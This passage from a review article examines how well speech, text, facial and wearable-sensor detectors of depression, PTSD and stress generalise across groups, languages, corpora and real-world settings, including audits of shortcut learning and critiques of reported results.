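| Group | Test sessions | Voice | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,080 | 0.779 | 0.825 |
| Men | 1,244 | 0.769 | 0.819 |
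| Women | 1,790 | 0.774 | 0.820 |
| White | 2,039 | 0.796 | 0.826 |
| African American | 241 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Asian American | 185 | 0.789 | 0.841 |
| Hispanic | 248 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

The voice detector was clearly worse for Hispanic speakers, but the size of the loss is uncertain because the margin of error is about ±0.08 with 248 sessions, a quarter of them from depressed people. A shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation, because the corpus had about as many training sessions from African American speakers and fewer from Asian American ones. Bilingualism might contribute. Yang and colleagues cite research in which English-Spanish bilinguals differed from people who spoke only English in pitch, jitter and shimmer, but Lu and colleagues don't report which languages their participants spoke.

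The text detector's AUC varied less between ethnic groups, which supports the idea that words generalize better than voice across speakers of one language. This advantage may not hold across languages, since the Italian detector that Ishikawa and Duke tested on CMDC ranked people better by sound than by words.

An AUC calculated within each group can also hide a cut-off that suits one group better than another. Jeon and colleagues' best detector, which used the first two formants, gave 48 false alarms, 43 of them for women. This is partly because women made up two-thirds of the participants, but the detector also had a higher false-alarm rate for women. Among recordings made when the speaker was not depressed, it flagged 38% of the women's and 9% of the men's. The researchers suspect that it treated normal sex differences in formants as signs of depression. If so, its scores might still rank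 women well among themselves, but the single cut-off would be too low for them.

### Language

Mandarin speakers use pitch to distinguish words, which leaves less freedom for pitch to vary with mood. This is a good reason to expect language to matter. But researchers who change the language nearly always change the corpus too, which makes the effect of language hard to isolate.

In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, detectors trained on English interviews were tested on ten Mandarin speakers. One network labelled nearly all of them depressed, while a logistic regression trained on the same interviews labelled all ten healthy. The test is too small to show an effect of language. It is also too hard, since even a logistic regression trained on other Mandarin speakers from the same corpus had an AUC of only 0.54 on these ten people.

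The paper also reports that a larger version of WavLM helped in English but hurt in Mandarin, perhaps because it was pretrained only on English. That result comes from the same ten people. When the researchers tested on all 52 MODMA speakers, one at a time, a logistic regression had an AUC of about 0.70 with either version.

In *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) took a network designed for Italian speech, trained it from scratch on the Mandarin recordings in MODMA, and tested it on speakers left out of training. Its average F1 over 50 runs was between 82% and 85%, depending on which interview questions they combined with the reading task. The 89.6% in their abstract comes from the best run. They describe the detector as generalising from Italian to Mandarin, but the results show that one design can learn from either language, not that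 a detector trained in Italian would work in Mandarin.

Tao and colleagues cite earlier work with mixed results across languages. In one study of speech recorded remotely in English, Spanish and Dutch, people with more severe depression spoke more slowly in all three languages. In another, the same design reached an F1 of 81% on a Chinese corpus and 67% on DAIC-WOZ. Tao and colleagues interpret this as a gap between tonal and non-tonal languages, but other differences between the corpora could explain it just as well.

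*Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on speakers who differ from the training speakers in both language and health. Multiple sclerosis can slow speech and make the voice harsh, so a detector might confuse it with depression. The researchers trained detectors on DAIC-WOZ and applied them to 50 Swiss German speakers with the disease, most of whom had little disability. They report an unweighted accuracy of 66%, and 74% for a detector that used only an estimate of how pleasant the speaker's emotion was.

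Judging by the reported recalls, both figures come from a test set that combines the 50 patients with 44 English speakers from DAIC-WOZ. Only four of the 17 depressed people in this set had multiple sclerosis. The detector with 74% accuracy found 13 of the 17. In a separate test on the English speakers alone, a detector with the same input found all 13 who were depressed. If the two detectors gave the same answers about the English speakers, the one with 74% accuracy missed all four depressed patients.

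### How many recordings a test needs

Groups of four or ten people can't give a reliable score, and even much larger samples can mislead. In their study of corpus size, Rutowski and colleagues trained detectors on between 200 and 51,000 spoken answers and tested them on between 200 and 7,000. They repeated each combination 25 times with different random samples. The table shows how many test answers they needed for the AUC to stay within 2.5% of its average:

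| Training answers | Text detector | Voice detector |
|---|---|---|
| 200 or 500 | More than 7,000 | More than 7,000 |
| 2,000 | 7,000 | More than 7,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 51,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

With fewer than about 500 training answers, the range of AUCs could include chance performance. The text detector's average AUC began to rise clearly at 2,000 training answers, but the voice detector's didn't until 20,000. The text detector may have needed fewer because its language model had already been trained on 80 gigabytes of text, whereas the voice detector had been trained on only 1,000 hours of speech. Both probably need more data than the table suggests, because the researchers always tuned them on a separate set of about 7,000 answers, which small studies don't have.

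The AUC varied with sample size in much the same way for speakers from the retirement community, but it was lower. A large test set therefore makes the loss from a change of speakers easier to measure but does not reduce it.

These numbers don't translate directly to E-DAIC, where each person contributes a whole interview instead of answers of about 80 seconds. Rutowski and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, for a fixed total amount of speech, voice detectors learn more from short recordings of many people than from long recordings of a few.

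## Audits of what the detectors rely on

During training, a model picks up whatever cues best predict its labels, including shortcuts such as background noise. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Testing on held-out recordings from the same corpus rarely reveals it, because those recordings usually contain the same shortcuts. Researchers audit for it by removing the person from the recordings, or the behaviour that should reveal the person's state, and checking whether a model can still predict the label.

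*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) describes two examples from medicine. Covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not make some models any worse at detecting COVID-19, and a classifier identified speakers with Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of their recordings. Such results are known as Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

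Some audits remove the cues a detector is meant to use and train a new classifier, called a probe, on what is left of the recordings. If the probe scores well, the corpus contains a shortcut. Other audits alter the input to a trained detector to test whether that detector responds to the change.

### Veterans and celebrities

Kathan and colleagues trained their detectors of post-traumatic stress on PTSD in the Wild, a collection of 634 interview videos. Its labels come from people's public statements about themselves, not from a diagnosis. *Is It PTSD or the Production?* traces the videos to 13 sources. Of the 317 PTSD videos, 269 come from two series of testimonials, mostly by veterans, and 43 are news or television clips. Of the 317 control videos, 244 come from the magazines GQ, WIRED and Vanity Fair. Eleven sources contain only one label, and the other two contain only controls apart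 from one PTSD video each, so a classifier that recognises the source can predict the label almost perfectly.

Even the resolution is enough to predict most of the labels. None of the PTSD videos is in 480p or 1080p, but 266 of the control videos are. A rule that labels those 266 as controls and all the others as PTSD would be right for 583 of the 634 videos, or 92%.

The researchers first tested on people who were not in the training data. A probe given only the file's metadata (its resolution, frame rate, duration and bitrate) had an AUC of 0.986. They gave another probe only the background, using software to remove the whole person, including hair and clothing, from each frame. Its AUC was 0.945. A face detector found a face in every original frame they checked, but in only 0.9% of the edited ones. Models that analysed the face had AUCs between 0.93 and 0.96.

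File format can't explain the background result, because a probe tested on frames with only the faces blacked out performed the same when all the frames had similar resolution and compression. The scene and framing are more likely causes. For example, the face fills 45% of the frame's height on average in PTSD videos, compared with 28% in control videos.

The audit also tested DeepVision, a recent published system that picks out frames in which the face has changed and learns which parts of them to weight most heavily. Its developers reported 77.8% accuracy on a selected subset of the videos. The auditors rebuilt it from the published description and reached 85% to 88% on the corpus's official split, but the probe with the faces blacked out reached 88.5%. Frames taken at regular intervals worked as well as those DeepVision's rule selected.

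### Stricter tests on the same videos

Keeping people apart does not remove the shortcut, since new people from the same video series share its style. The researchers therefore divided the videos into three groups, each with its own PTSD and control sources, and tested on each group after training on the other two. In the third group, which has 134 videos, 48 of them PTSD, the metadata probe turned out to do no better than guessing. They call this group the metadata-balanced subset. The AUCs were:

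| Input | New people | New sources | Metadata-balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| File metadata | 0.986 | 0.835 | 0.505 |
| Background, person removed | 0.945 | 0.876 | 0.681 |
| Face | 0.93–0.96 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Voice, everyone in the video | 0.991 | 0.924 | 0.781 |
| Voice, interviewee only | 0.990 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
| Transcript of the interviewee | 0.998 | 0.974 | 0.923 |

The middle column understates how useful metadata is. Its 0.835 is an average over the three groups, one of which scored 0.505, so the other two must have scored about 1.00. Testing on new sources is therefore not enough if the new sources differ in the same way as the old ones.

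On the balanced subset, guessing would give an AUC between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 19 out of 20 tests. The face models scored above that range, but so did the background. The subset is also not fully balanced, because its PTSD videos still have a higher bitrate, larger faces and about twice as many speakers. The metadata probe fails on this subset because the rules it learned from other sources don't apply there, even though the two classes' files still differ.

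To check that the results did not depend on one grouping, the researchers also held out 18 different pairs of PTSD and control sources. Facial features outperformed the background in 11 of them, with a median advantage of 0.009. Faces may still contain some information that backgrounds lack. Adding facial features to the background probe raised its AUC by 0.032 on new sources (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.053), but by almost nothing on new people from familiar sources.

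### Voice or topic?

The voice detector held up much better than the face detector. Sound production is unlikely to be the reason, because a probe given 14 features of it, such as background noise and number of speakers, scored only 0.481 on the balanced subset. Using only the interviewee's speech raised the voice detector's AUC from 0.781 to 0.886, so the useful information seems to be in that speech. The researchers identified the interviewee's speech by matching the audio to mouth movements, and did not check the result by listening.

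The voice probe used an embedding that reflects some of the words spoken as well as the sound. When the researchers used only the eGeMAPS measurements, which describe the sound, the AUC was 0.648. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs in the transcript reached 0.923, higher than any version of the voice probe.

The words most predictive of PTSD included "veterans" and "therapy", while those predictive of the control group included "favorite" and "essentials", which come from lifestyle videos. Deleting words about diagnosis, treatment, trauma and the military left the transcript's AUC at 0.933, so the difference in topic must extend well beyond those words.

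The researchers then subtracted from the voice scores whatever the transcript could predict. The remaining signal had an AUC of 0.662, slightly above the range expected from guessing. It might reflect PTSD, but the corpus has no demographic data to rule out age, sex or accent. Reliance on topic would also be consistent with the sharp drop in performance that Kathan and colleagues found on German speakers who all read the same stories, although their test was too small to confirm this.

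### Available shortcuts and used ones

A probe can show that a shortcut is available, but not that a given detector uses it. The face models in this audit received cropped faces, so they could not have used the furniture or scenery available to the background probe. Any production cue they used must have been in the crop, perhaps lighting, make-up or a bit of clothing at the edge.

Two findings suggest that such cues contributed. In the rebuilt DeepVision, 39% of the model's attention fell within the outline of the face, hardly more than the 32% expected if attention were spread evenly. In many videos, most of the attention fell on hair, clothing and the borders of the crop. However, attention is only a rough guide to what determines a model's output.

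The scores of a face model and the background probe also had a rank correlation of 0.83. Some correlation is inevitable because both usually rank PTSD videos above controls. Two classifiers with these AUCs would have a correlation of about 0.6 even if their scores were unrelated within each class. The higher observed correlation means they also tend to rank videos within a class in the same order, as they would if both responded to the source.

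Polak and colleagues tested more directly whether detectors learn a shortcut. They shuffled the depression labels among the people within each of their five pooled corpora. This breaks any link between voice and depression but doesn't change each corpus's share of depressed people, so the only useful thing left to learn is which corpora have a higher share.

Detectors trained on the shuffled labels scored 0.060 higher on new people from the pooled corpora than on a corpus left out of training. When the researchers used only three or four of the corpora, whose shares were more alike, the gap was 0.003 or 0.023. The detectors therefore learn the shortcut, but its effect is much smaller than the gap of at least 0.2 that the same kinds of detector showed with the real labels. Some of the remaining gap may come from real signs of depression that don't carry over from one corpus to another.

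### Classifying silence

Jouaiti and Ma searched for shortcuts in five clinical speech corpora. They trained the same kind of classifier on the full recordings, on only the first second of each, and on only the parts that software classified as non-speech. They kept about a fifth of the speakers for testing. One corpus was E-DAIC, where 84% of the recordings contain no speech at all in the first second, and the rest often start with the experimenter's voice. The results for depression were:

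| Features | First second | Silence | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComParE (6,373 acoustic features) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| eGeMAPS | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Silence does about as well as speech, but this is less alarming than it may look because the scores are weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size. Jouaiti and Ma used the uncorrected labels, under which 66 of the 275 people are depressed. A program that always answers "not depressed" would have an F1 of 2 × 209 / (275 + 209) = 0.864 for that class and 0 for the other, which gives a weighted average of 0.864 × 209/275 = 0.66.

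Classifiers using only silence therefore scored between 0 and 0.08 higher than this constant answer, on only about 55 test speakers. The exact baseline depends on how many of those speakers were depressed, and would be 0.57 with the proportions of the official test set. Scores were hardly better with the full recordings than with silence, so these classifiers may have found little sign of depression, real or spurious, in either.

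Another reason for caution is that the scores for the first second and the full recording are identical to two decimals for all three feature sets. In the other four corpora, they usually differ. This could be a coincidence, or a processing error may have put much the same audio into both tests.

The evidence for a shortcut is stronger in UCLASS, a corpus in which every speaker stutters. With no speakers without a stutter to compare, Jouaiti and Ma instead tried to predict whether each recording was made in a clinic or at University College London. Using silence alone, they reached a weighted F1 of 0.89 with wav2vec 2.0. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score that high only if about 93% of the test recordings came from one site. After noise removal, the score for silence fell to 0.66, as expected if background noise had identified the site. The features therefore contain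 information about the site, although this does not show that stuttering detectors use it. That information becomes a problem when patients and healthy speakers are recorded in different places.

The remaining corpora give a mixed picture:

- **TORGO** contains speakers with and without dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech. Silence scored 0.82 to 0.90, and the full recordings 0.72 to 0.87. There are only 15 speakers, so a fifth of them is three people.
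- **Neurovoz** covers Parkinson's disease, with nearly equal numbers of patients and healthy speakers. Silence scored 0.65 to 0.71, almost as high as the full recordings, although everyone was recorded with the same equipment.
- **MDVR-KCL** also covers Parkinson's disease. Silence scored 0.46 to 0.59 and the full recordings 0.74 to 0.87, so the speech itself seems to have mattered, though only about seven speakers were in the test.

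The software may leave breaths, faint voicing and the ends of words in the silence, and a disease can affect all of these. A detector that scores well on silence in Neurovoz could therefore be relying partly on real signs of disease.

### Reading only the interviewer

In an interview, an audit can remove everything the participant said. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained models on the words of Ellie, the animated interviewer, and compared them with models trained on the participants' words. They used Longformer and a graph network, the kind that links words to interviews. The test covered 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed people. The number of errors, in brackets, can be worked out from the F1 scores of the two classes:

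| Words used | Longformer, macro-F1 | Graph network, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's | 0.72 (9 errors) | 0.85 (5 errors) |
| Ellie's | 0.84 (5 errors) | 0.88 (4 errors) |
| Both (depressed only if the two models agree) | 0.79 (6 errors) | 0.90 (3 errors) |

The graph network's results using Ellie's words and using the participant's differ by only one interview, so the table is poor evidence that Ellie's words are the better source. Surprisingly, a model can do this well without using anything the participant said.

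The graph network assigns a probability of depression to each word, so the researchers could see which words it relied on. These were spread across the whole interview when the network used the participants' words, but with Ellie's words they were concentrated in a short stretch after the halfway point, where she asks about past mental health problems. Longformer's results confirmed this. It scored 0.84 with only the second half of Ellie's words, the same as with all of them, but 0.60 with only the first half.

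In one interview, the model relied on four follow-up questions, such as "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop", but not on the earlier question of whether the participant had ever been diagnosed with depression. Ellie may ask anyone the earlier question, but the hidden operators who controlled her asked the follow-ups because the participant had said yes. Her questions therefore depend partly on the participant's answers, as did the follow-up questions that lengthened the clinical calls in the PRIORI project.

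The follow-up questions are an informative but unreliable sign of depression. Someone who has recovered after years of therapy would get the same questions as someone who is still ill, while a depressed person who had never sought help would not get them. A different interviewer might never raise the subject.

Watawana and colleagues, from the same research group, extended the test to other corpora and to interviews that had not been used to choose the models' settings. On DAIC-WOZ, the graph network using Ellie's words again scored 0.88 on the development interviews, but only 0.62 on the test set, where the participants' words gave 0.59. With Longformer, the participants' words did better on the test set, at 0.68 against 0.53. On E-DAIC's test set, Ellie's words did better, at 0.56 against 0.40. The interviewer's words were still informative in these tests, but much less so than on the development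 interviews.

The most extreme result came from the Italian interviews in ANDROIDS, where Longformer reached a macro-F1 of 0.98 from the interviewers' words and 0.79 from the participants'. The graph network focused on questions about family, work and the past week. It isn't obvious why these questions should reveal a diagnosis, since the interviewers were told to say as little as possible.

The transcripts may be part of the explanation. For ANDROIDS and E-DAIC, the researchers treated everything between the participant's turns as the interviewer's speech and transcribed it automatically. In one E-DAIC excerpt, the transcript has Ellie, the interviewer, saying "Thanks for watching!", which makes no sense in an interview but is a phrase that speech recognition sometimes produces from near-silence. Some of the interviewer's "words" may therefore come from pauses or room noise, in which case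 a detector that uses them could be relying on features of the recording as well as on how the interview was conducted.

Language models that have never seen the labels learn much less about depression from the interviewer's questions than trained models do. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* reports a median AUC of 0.59 when general-purpose models rated people from the interviewer's words alone. A human reader might guess that someone asked about therapy has had problems, but most of the trained models' advantage presumably comes from learning how one set of interviewers behaved.

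### An attempt to remove the cue

The simplest remedy is to leave out the interviewer's words, but those words give context to the participant's answers. Zhang and Poellabauer (2025), in *Mitigating Interviewer Bias in Multimodal Depression Detection*, tried to keep the context and remove the shortcut. Their network receives the questions along with the participant's words and voice. They used a language model to sort the questions into seven types, such as open-ended, supportive and specific probing, and then used adversarial training to push the network towards features that don't reveal the type of question.

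They tested it on DAIC-WOZ, ANDROIDS and EATD, a corpus of Chinese students who each answered three questions. The scores are F1 for the depressed class:

| Version of the network | DAIC-WOZ | EATD | ANDROIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns to recognise question types | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Learns to hide question types | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Has no training on question types | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

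Zhang and Poellabauer compare the first two rows and conclude that question types are a shortcut in DAIC-WOZ, and that hiding them removes the shortcut with a modest loss of performance. The first row supports the idea of a shortcut, since learning the types helped only on DAIC-WOZ. But the last row, where the types are ignored, is a fairer baseline for the remedy, and hiding the types made almost no difference compared with ignoring them.

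The finished network also still depends on the questions. Without them, its F1 on DAIC-WOZ fell from 0.82 to 0.70, perhaps because it lost useful context, the shortcut or both. When the researchers trained it on DAIC-WOZ, it reached AUCs of 0.79 on ANDROIDS and 0.74 on EATD, close to the 0.80 and 0.75 it reached when trained on those corpora. This is unusually good transfer, but they did not run the same test without adversarial training, so another part of the design, such as the multilingual speech and text models, may explain it.

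Their results also conflict with those of Watawana and colleagues. A graph network trained on the interviewers' words in ANDROIDS had an F1 of 0.59 in one study and 0.97 in the other. Different definitions of F1 can't explain the gap, because calling everyone in ANDROIDS depressed would score 0.71 on the measure that Zhang and Poellabauer use. Both teams made their own automatic transcripts, so the cause may be in how they split and transcribed the recordings. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 0.97 is weak evidence about how Italian interviewers question depressed people.

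### When people talk about their symptoms

Participants' answers still reflect the interviewer's questions after the interviewer's speech is removed. A participant who has been asked about sleep will talk about sleep, and a text detector may respond to the topic as much as to the person. Ishikawa and Duke tested this on E-DAIC by giving trained detectors different parts of the same person's interview.

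A language model rated short passages of each interview from 0 (no depressive topic) to 3 (strong and direct talk of the speaker's own symptoms). The researchers used the ratings to assemble a symptom-dense and a symptom-light part for each person, each with at least ten seconds of speech. Both parts come from the same person on the same day, so they have the same PHQ-8 score.

The text detector's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average for the symptom-dense part of the conversation, while the audio detector's was 0.004 lower. Among the 132 people with usable data for both detectors, the text score rose by 0.41 more than the audio score, and the result was similar in all five repetitions of the training. With a cut-off of 0.5, a rise of 0.42 would move someone's score from 0.2 to 0.62 and change the classification from healthy to depressed, so the decision could depend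 on which part of the conversation the detector received.

The steady audio score is not necessarily a strength, because audio detectors often perform close to chance on E-DAIC, and a detector that had learned nothing useful would also score both parts similarly. The comparison also favours a large effect for text because a language model chose the passages by reading their words. Ishikawa and Duke acknowledge that selecting passages another way could change the size of the effect. They report the average rise for all participants together, but if the rise was much larger for depressed people than for others, talk of symptoms could be helping the detector tell them apart.

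One reply is that detectors should use talk of symptoms, since clinicians diagnose depression largely by asking about mood, sleep and appetite. Ishikawa and Duke agree that such a signal is "not necessarily invalid". By this argument, symptom talk differs from a video's resolution, which is unrelated to health.

The reply is sound for a detector that analyses clinical interviews, but it changes what a high score means. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) interviewed 110 people at a university, each twice in one session. The first was a life-history interview about work, relationships, health and coping. The second was a diagnostic interview that covered the symptoms of depression one by one, and the answers determined each person's depression score.

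Language models that read the diagnostic interview reproduced its score almost perfectly, unsurprisingly, since the score was based on the same answers. Li and colleagues regard this as a test of whether a model can act as a second rater, not of whether it can detect depression. When they compared the models' predictions with an independent measure, the PHQ-9 questionnaire, the advantage of the diagnostic interview disappeared, and predictions from both interviews correlated with the questionnaire at about 0.54.

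Explicit symptom questions may therefore be less necessary than the near-perfect scores suggest. But the life-history interview also touched on symptoms, since it included questions about sleep, eating and mental health. With 110 people, each correlation could also be off by more than 0.1, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two interviews.

Talking about symptoms is also not specific to depression. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, some people scored below the PHQ-8 cut-off but had many symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The language models flagged them as depressed more often than their scores would predict. The models also flagged people who talked more. Flagging people with post-traumatic stress might be acceptable in a screening interview, because they may need help too. It would be a more serious fault in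 a detector meant to choose a treatment or follow one illness over time.

Relying on symptom talk is hardest to justify in passive monitoring, where nobody asks about symptoms. If people are willing to describe their sleep and mood, a questionnaire can collect the same information in a few minutes. A detector for everyday speech is worth having only if it also works when people talk about other things.

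## Performance in routine care and daily life

Field studies test detectors on people who might use them, often through their own phones and watches, and with the mix of mild and severe symptoms expected in a real service. They show the combined effect of changes that controlled experiments examine one at a time. Recital 44 of the European Union's AI Act cites limited generalisability as a reason for restricting emotion recognition, so field results matter to regulators as well as clinics.

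Researchers have less control over conditions in daily life, so when a detector does badly there, it is hard to tell how much the device, the topic, the speakers or the labels contributed. Companies also own many of the detectors and run the tests themselves, so the evaluations are often not independent.

### Calls at a health insurer

Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, tested a depression detector on 2,007 recorded calls between members of a US health plan and their case managers. On each call, the case manager read the PHQ-9 aloud. The researchers left out the question about suicidal thoughts to get a PHQ-8 score, and cut the questionnaire from the audio and transcript. The detector combines a wav2vec 2.0 model that processes the member's voice with a language model that processes the transcript.

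The researchers used 1,336 calls to refine the detector and 671 calls from other members to test it. For detecting a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, the test AUC was 0.81. Sensitivity and specificity were both 0.72 at the cut-off that made them equal on the test calls. A clinic would have to choose its cut-off beforehand and might get a less even result. Predicted scores were off by 4.1 points on average, compared with roughly 5 points if everyone were given the average score.

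In the test, 56% of members scored 10 or more. At that prevalence, about 77% of positive results would be correct, compared with about one in eight at a prevalence of 5%.

Ellipsis Health, which developed the detector, processed the calls and ran the analyses, and staff of both the company and the insurer co-wrote the paper. The company didn't receive the questionnaire scores for the test calls until it had reported its predictions. This makes it harder to tune a detector to the test, but the test wasn't a new setting, because the refinement calls came from the same insurer and the same years. Karlin and colleagues don't report how the detector performed before refinement, which would have shown how much its performance dropped when it was first applied to these calls.

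The language model also received the case manager's side of the conversation. A case manager who has just heard a high questionnaire score may bring up therapy or safety, much as Ellie's operators asked follow-up questions in DAIC-WOZ. Errors in separating the two speakers also made the questionnaire harder to remove. Nobody has measured how much either problem raised the model's measured performance.

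The paper gives exactly the same AUC for every age group, both sexes and every level of social disadvantage, which is very unlikely to be right. The CCCs do differ, ranging from 0.61 for the least disadvantaged members to 0.44 for the most disadvantaged, although that last group had only 51 people. In the 110 test calls with case managers who don't specialise in mental health, the CCC was 0.46, compared with 0.55 in the other test calls.

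In 42 calls, the detector's prediction and the questionnaire differed by at least two severity categories. Therapists who listened to these calls agreed with the prediction twice as often as with the questionnaire. Karlin and colleagues take this as a sign that some members had under- or overreported their symptoms. But the therapists' judgments, like the predictions, were based on the calls without the questionnaire, so the two may have agreed because they were based on the same incomplete evidence.

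### Patients who have partly recovered

The German group that studied the effect of telling people to sound convincing has also tested a voice detector on patients in ordinary treatment. Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder from Paralinguistic Speech*, used 550 telephone interviews with 267 patients from ten clinics, some still in hospital and others discharged up to a year earlier. A structured diagnostic interview established whether each patient was depressed at the time, which was true for 28% of the recordings. The detector used only the sound of the voice (paralinguistic speech), and the researchers compared it with standard depression scales:

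| Measure | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 66% | 70% | 62% |
| PHQ-9, score of 10 or more | 73% | 66% | 80% |
| Hamilton scale, score of 8 or more | 73% | 83% | 62% |

Among 100 former patients, 30 of whom have become depressed again, the voice detector would detect 21 of the 30 and raise 27 false alarms. (The paper's version of this example gives 21 false alarms, which doesn't match the specificity it reports.) The PHQ-9, which takes about five minutes, would detect 20 and raise 14 false alarms. The balanced accuracy stayed at 73% when the voice was added to the PHQ-9 answers.

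Bauer and colleagues expected a lower score than in much of the earlier research, partly because they included people with some remaining symptoms but no current diagnosis. Many studies leave these people out by comparing depressed patients with healthy volunteers, but they are common among patients in treatment and are the ones a monitoring service most needs to classify. When they are included, the detector has to separate people just above the diagnostic threshold from people just below it, and their voices may hardly differ.

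This explanation is plausible, but the study had no healthy comparison group to confirm it. Telephone recording may also have contributed. Bauer and colleagues cite a study in which one method reached a balanced accuracy of 91% on laboratory recordings and 72% on field recordings.

The detector may score even lower than 66% in a new clinic, because the researchers trained and tested it on interviews from the same project. The recordings were also Hamilton interviews, in which the PRIORI project found that people with more symptoms tend to give longer answers. Bauer and colleagues doubt that this affected their detector, but they had no other kind of conversation to test it on.

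### Reading aloud at home for 18 months

RADAR-MDD followed people with recurrent depression in the United Kingdom, Spain and the Netherlands. Every two weeks for up to 18 months, an app prompted them to fill in the PHQ-8, read part of a fable aloud and talk about something they were looking forward to. In *Multilingual markers of depression in remotely collected speech samples*, Cummins, Dineley and colleagues (2023) looked for links between PHQ-8 scores and 28 voice features among the 585 people enrolled while the project was collecting speech.

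When reading aloud, people with worse symptoms spoke more slowly and quietly in all three languages. Because everyone had the same tasks and app, this is better evidence of a sign that carries across languages than a comparison of unrelated corpora. The links were weak, however. The table shows how much lower the PHQ-8 score was when a feature was one standard deviation higher:

| Feature | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Spain |
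|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 0.20 points | 0.44 points | 0.27 points |
| Loudness | 0.28 points | 0.43 points | 0.34 points |

Even in the Dutch group, the difference between a very slow reading and a very fast one (four standard deviations) corresponds to less than two points on a 24-point scale. A difference that small would rarely affect treatment.

Other features were less consistent. In free speech, British and Dutch people with worse symptoms spoke more slowly, but there was no evidence of a link in the Spanish group. Shimmer was lower in British and Dutch people with worse symptoms when they read aloud, but higher in depressed people at the Aachen clinic. It therefore seems a poor choice for a detector that has to work in several places.

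### From a group difference to an individual prediction

A feature can have a statistically reliable link with depression across hundreds of people and still be of little use for predicting depression in any one of them. Individual prediction requires the difference associated with depression to be large compared with the ordinary variation between people.

In *Identifying Vocal and Facial Biomarkers of Depression in Large-Scale Remote Recordings*, Hidalgo Julia, Lewis and colleagues (2025) measured voices and facial expressions in recordings made through a phone app. An animated character in the app asked people with symptoms of depression to describe a recent emotional experience for 90 seconds. Participants did this up to six times over about three months, and the main analysis covers 4,875 recordings from 954 people. Many features were significantly associated with scores on the PHQ-8,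 a depression questionnaire, and negative language had the strongest association. People who smiled more had lower scores, and participants spoke faster and louder on days when they were less depressed than usual for them.

The researchers then tried to predict PHQ-8 scores from all the features together, using the recordings with usable sound and video. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a prediction explains:

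| Prediction based on | R² | Average error, PHQ-8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the group | 0.00 | 3.79 |
| Recordings alone | 0.07 | 3.63 |
| Person's own average score | 0.49 | 2.47 |
| Recordings and a personal baseline | 0.54 | 2.43 |

The recordings alone reduced the average error by 0.16 points. The paper's description of the estimates as accurate applies only to the version with a personal baseline, which is unavailable for new patients because it requires earlier questionnaires from the same person.

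Even the increase from 0.49 to 0.54 may not come entirely from the recordings. The combined model pulls a baseline calculated from only a few scores towards the group average, which usually improves predictions even without recordings. A version with this adjustment but no recordings would have shown how much the voice and face added. In the detector's favour, everyone had at least mild symptoms at recruitment, which leaves less variation to explain than in the general population.

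A commercial score illustrates the same gap between group and individual. Sonde Health's app averages eight voice features, such as pause length and pitch variability, into a "mental fitness" score from 0 to 100. In a study run by the company, Larsen, Murton and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the efficacy and value proposition of mental fitness vocal biomarkers*, compared it with a symptom checklist in 104 psychiatric outpatients in Pittsburgh. Most filled in the checklist twice. These are the results for the recording closest in time to each checklist:

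| Voice category | Checklists | With moderate or severe symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 51 | 26 (51%) |
| Good | 99 | 63 (64%) |
| Pay attention | 27 | 21 (78%) |

Symptoms were 1.53 times as common in the lowest category, "Pay attention", as in the highest, "Excellent" (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.14). The interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats two checklists from one person as independent. The score seems to be somewhat related to symptoms across the group, but half of the "Excellent" results belonged to people with moderate or severe symptoms, and the "Pay attention" category included only 21 of the 110 cases.

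Averaging the recordings from two weeks on either side of the checklist raised the ratio to 2.00, which Larsen and colleagues present as a benefit of frequent use. However, the number of cases in the "Pay attention" category fell from 21 to 13, because averaging moves extreme scores towards the middle. The company chose the ratio as its main measure on the grounds that the app is not a diagnostic test. This is reasonable, but a user who sees "Excellent" may still take it as reassurance.

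### Stress detectors outside the laboratory

Wristbands and chest straps can record all day without the wearer having to speak. Stress detectors typically use heart rate, heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats), skin temperature and electrodermal activity (the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating). Researchers often train these detectors on data from laboratory tasks such as the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview followed by surprise mental arithmetic. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* found that only 9 of 29 stress studies took place in real-world conditions.

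Early results were encouraging. *Monitoring stress with a wrist device using context* (Gjoreski, Luštrek and colleagues, 2017) combined a laboratory-trained detector with information about the wearer's activity. On 55 days of real-life data, the system found 70% of stress events, and 95% of its alarms were correct. *Continuous Detection of Physiological Stress with Commodity Hardware* (Mishra, Pope and colleagues, 2020) tested a commercial heart monitor on 26 people and reported an F1 of up to 0.87 in the laboratory and 0.66 in daily life. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in how common stress was in the two settings, since F1 depends on prevalence.

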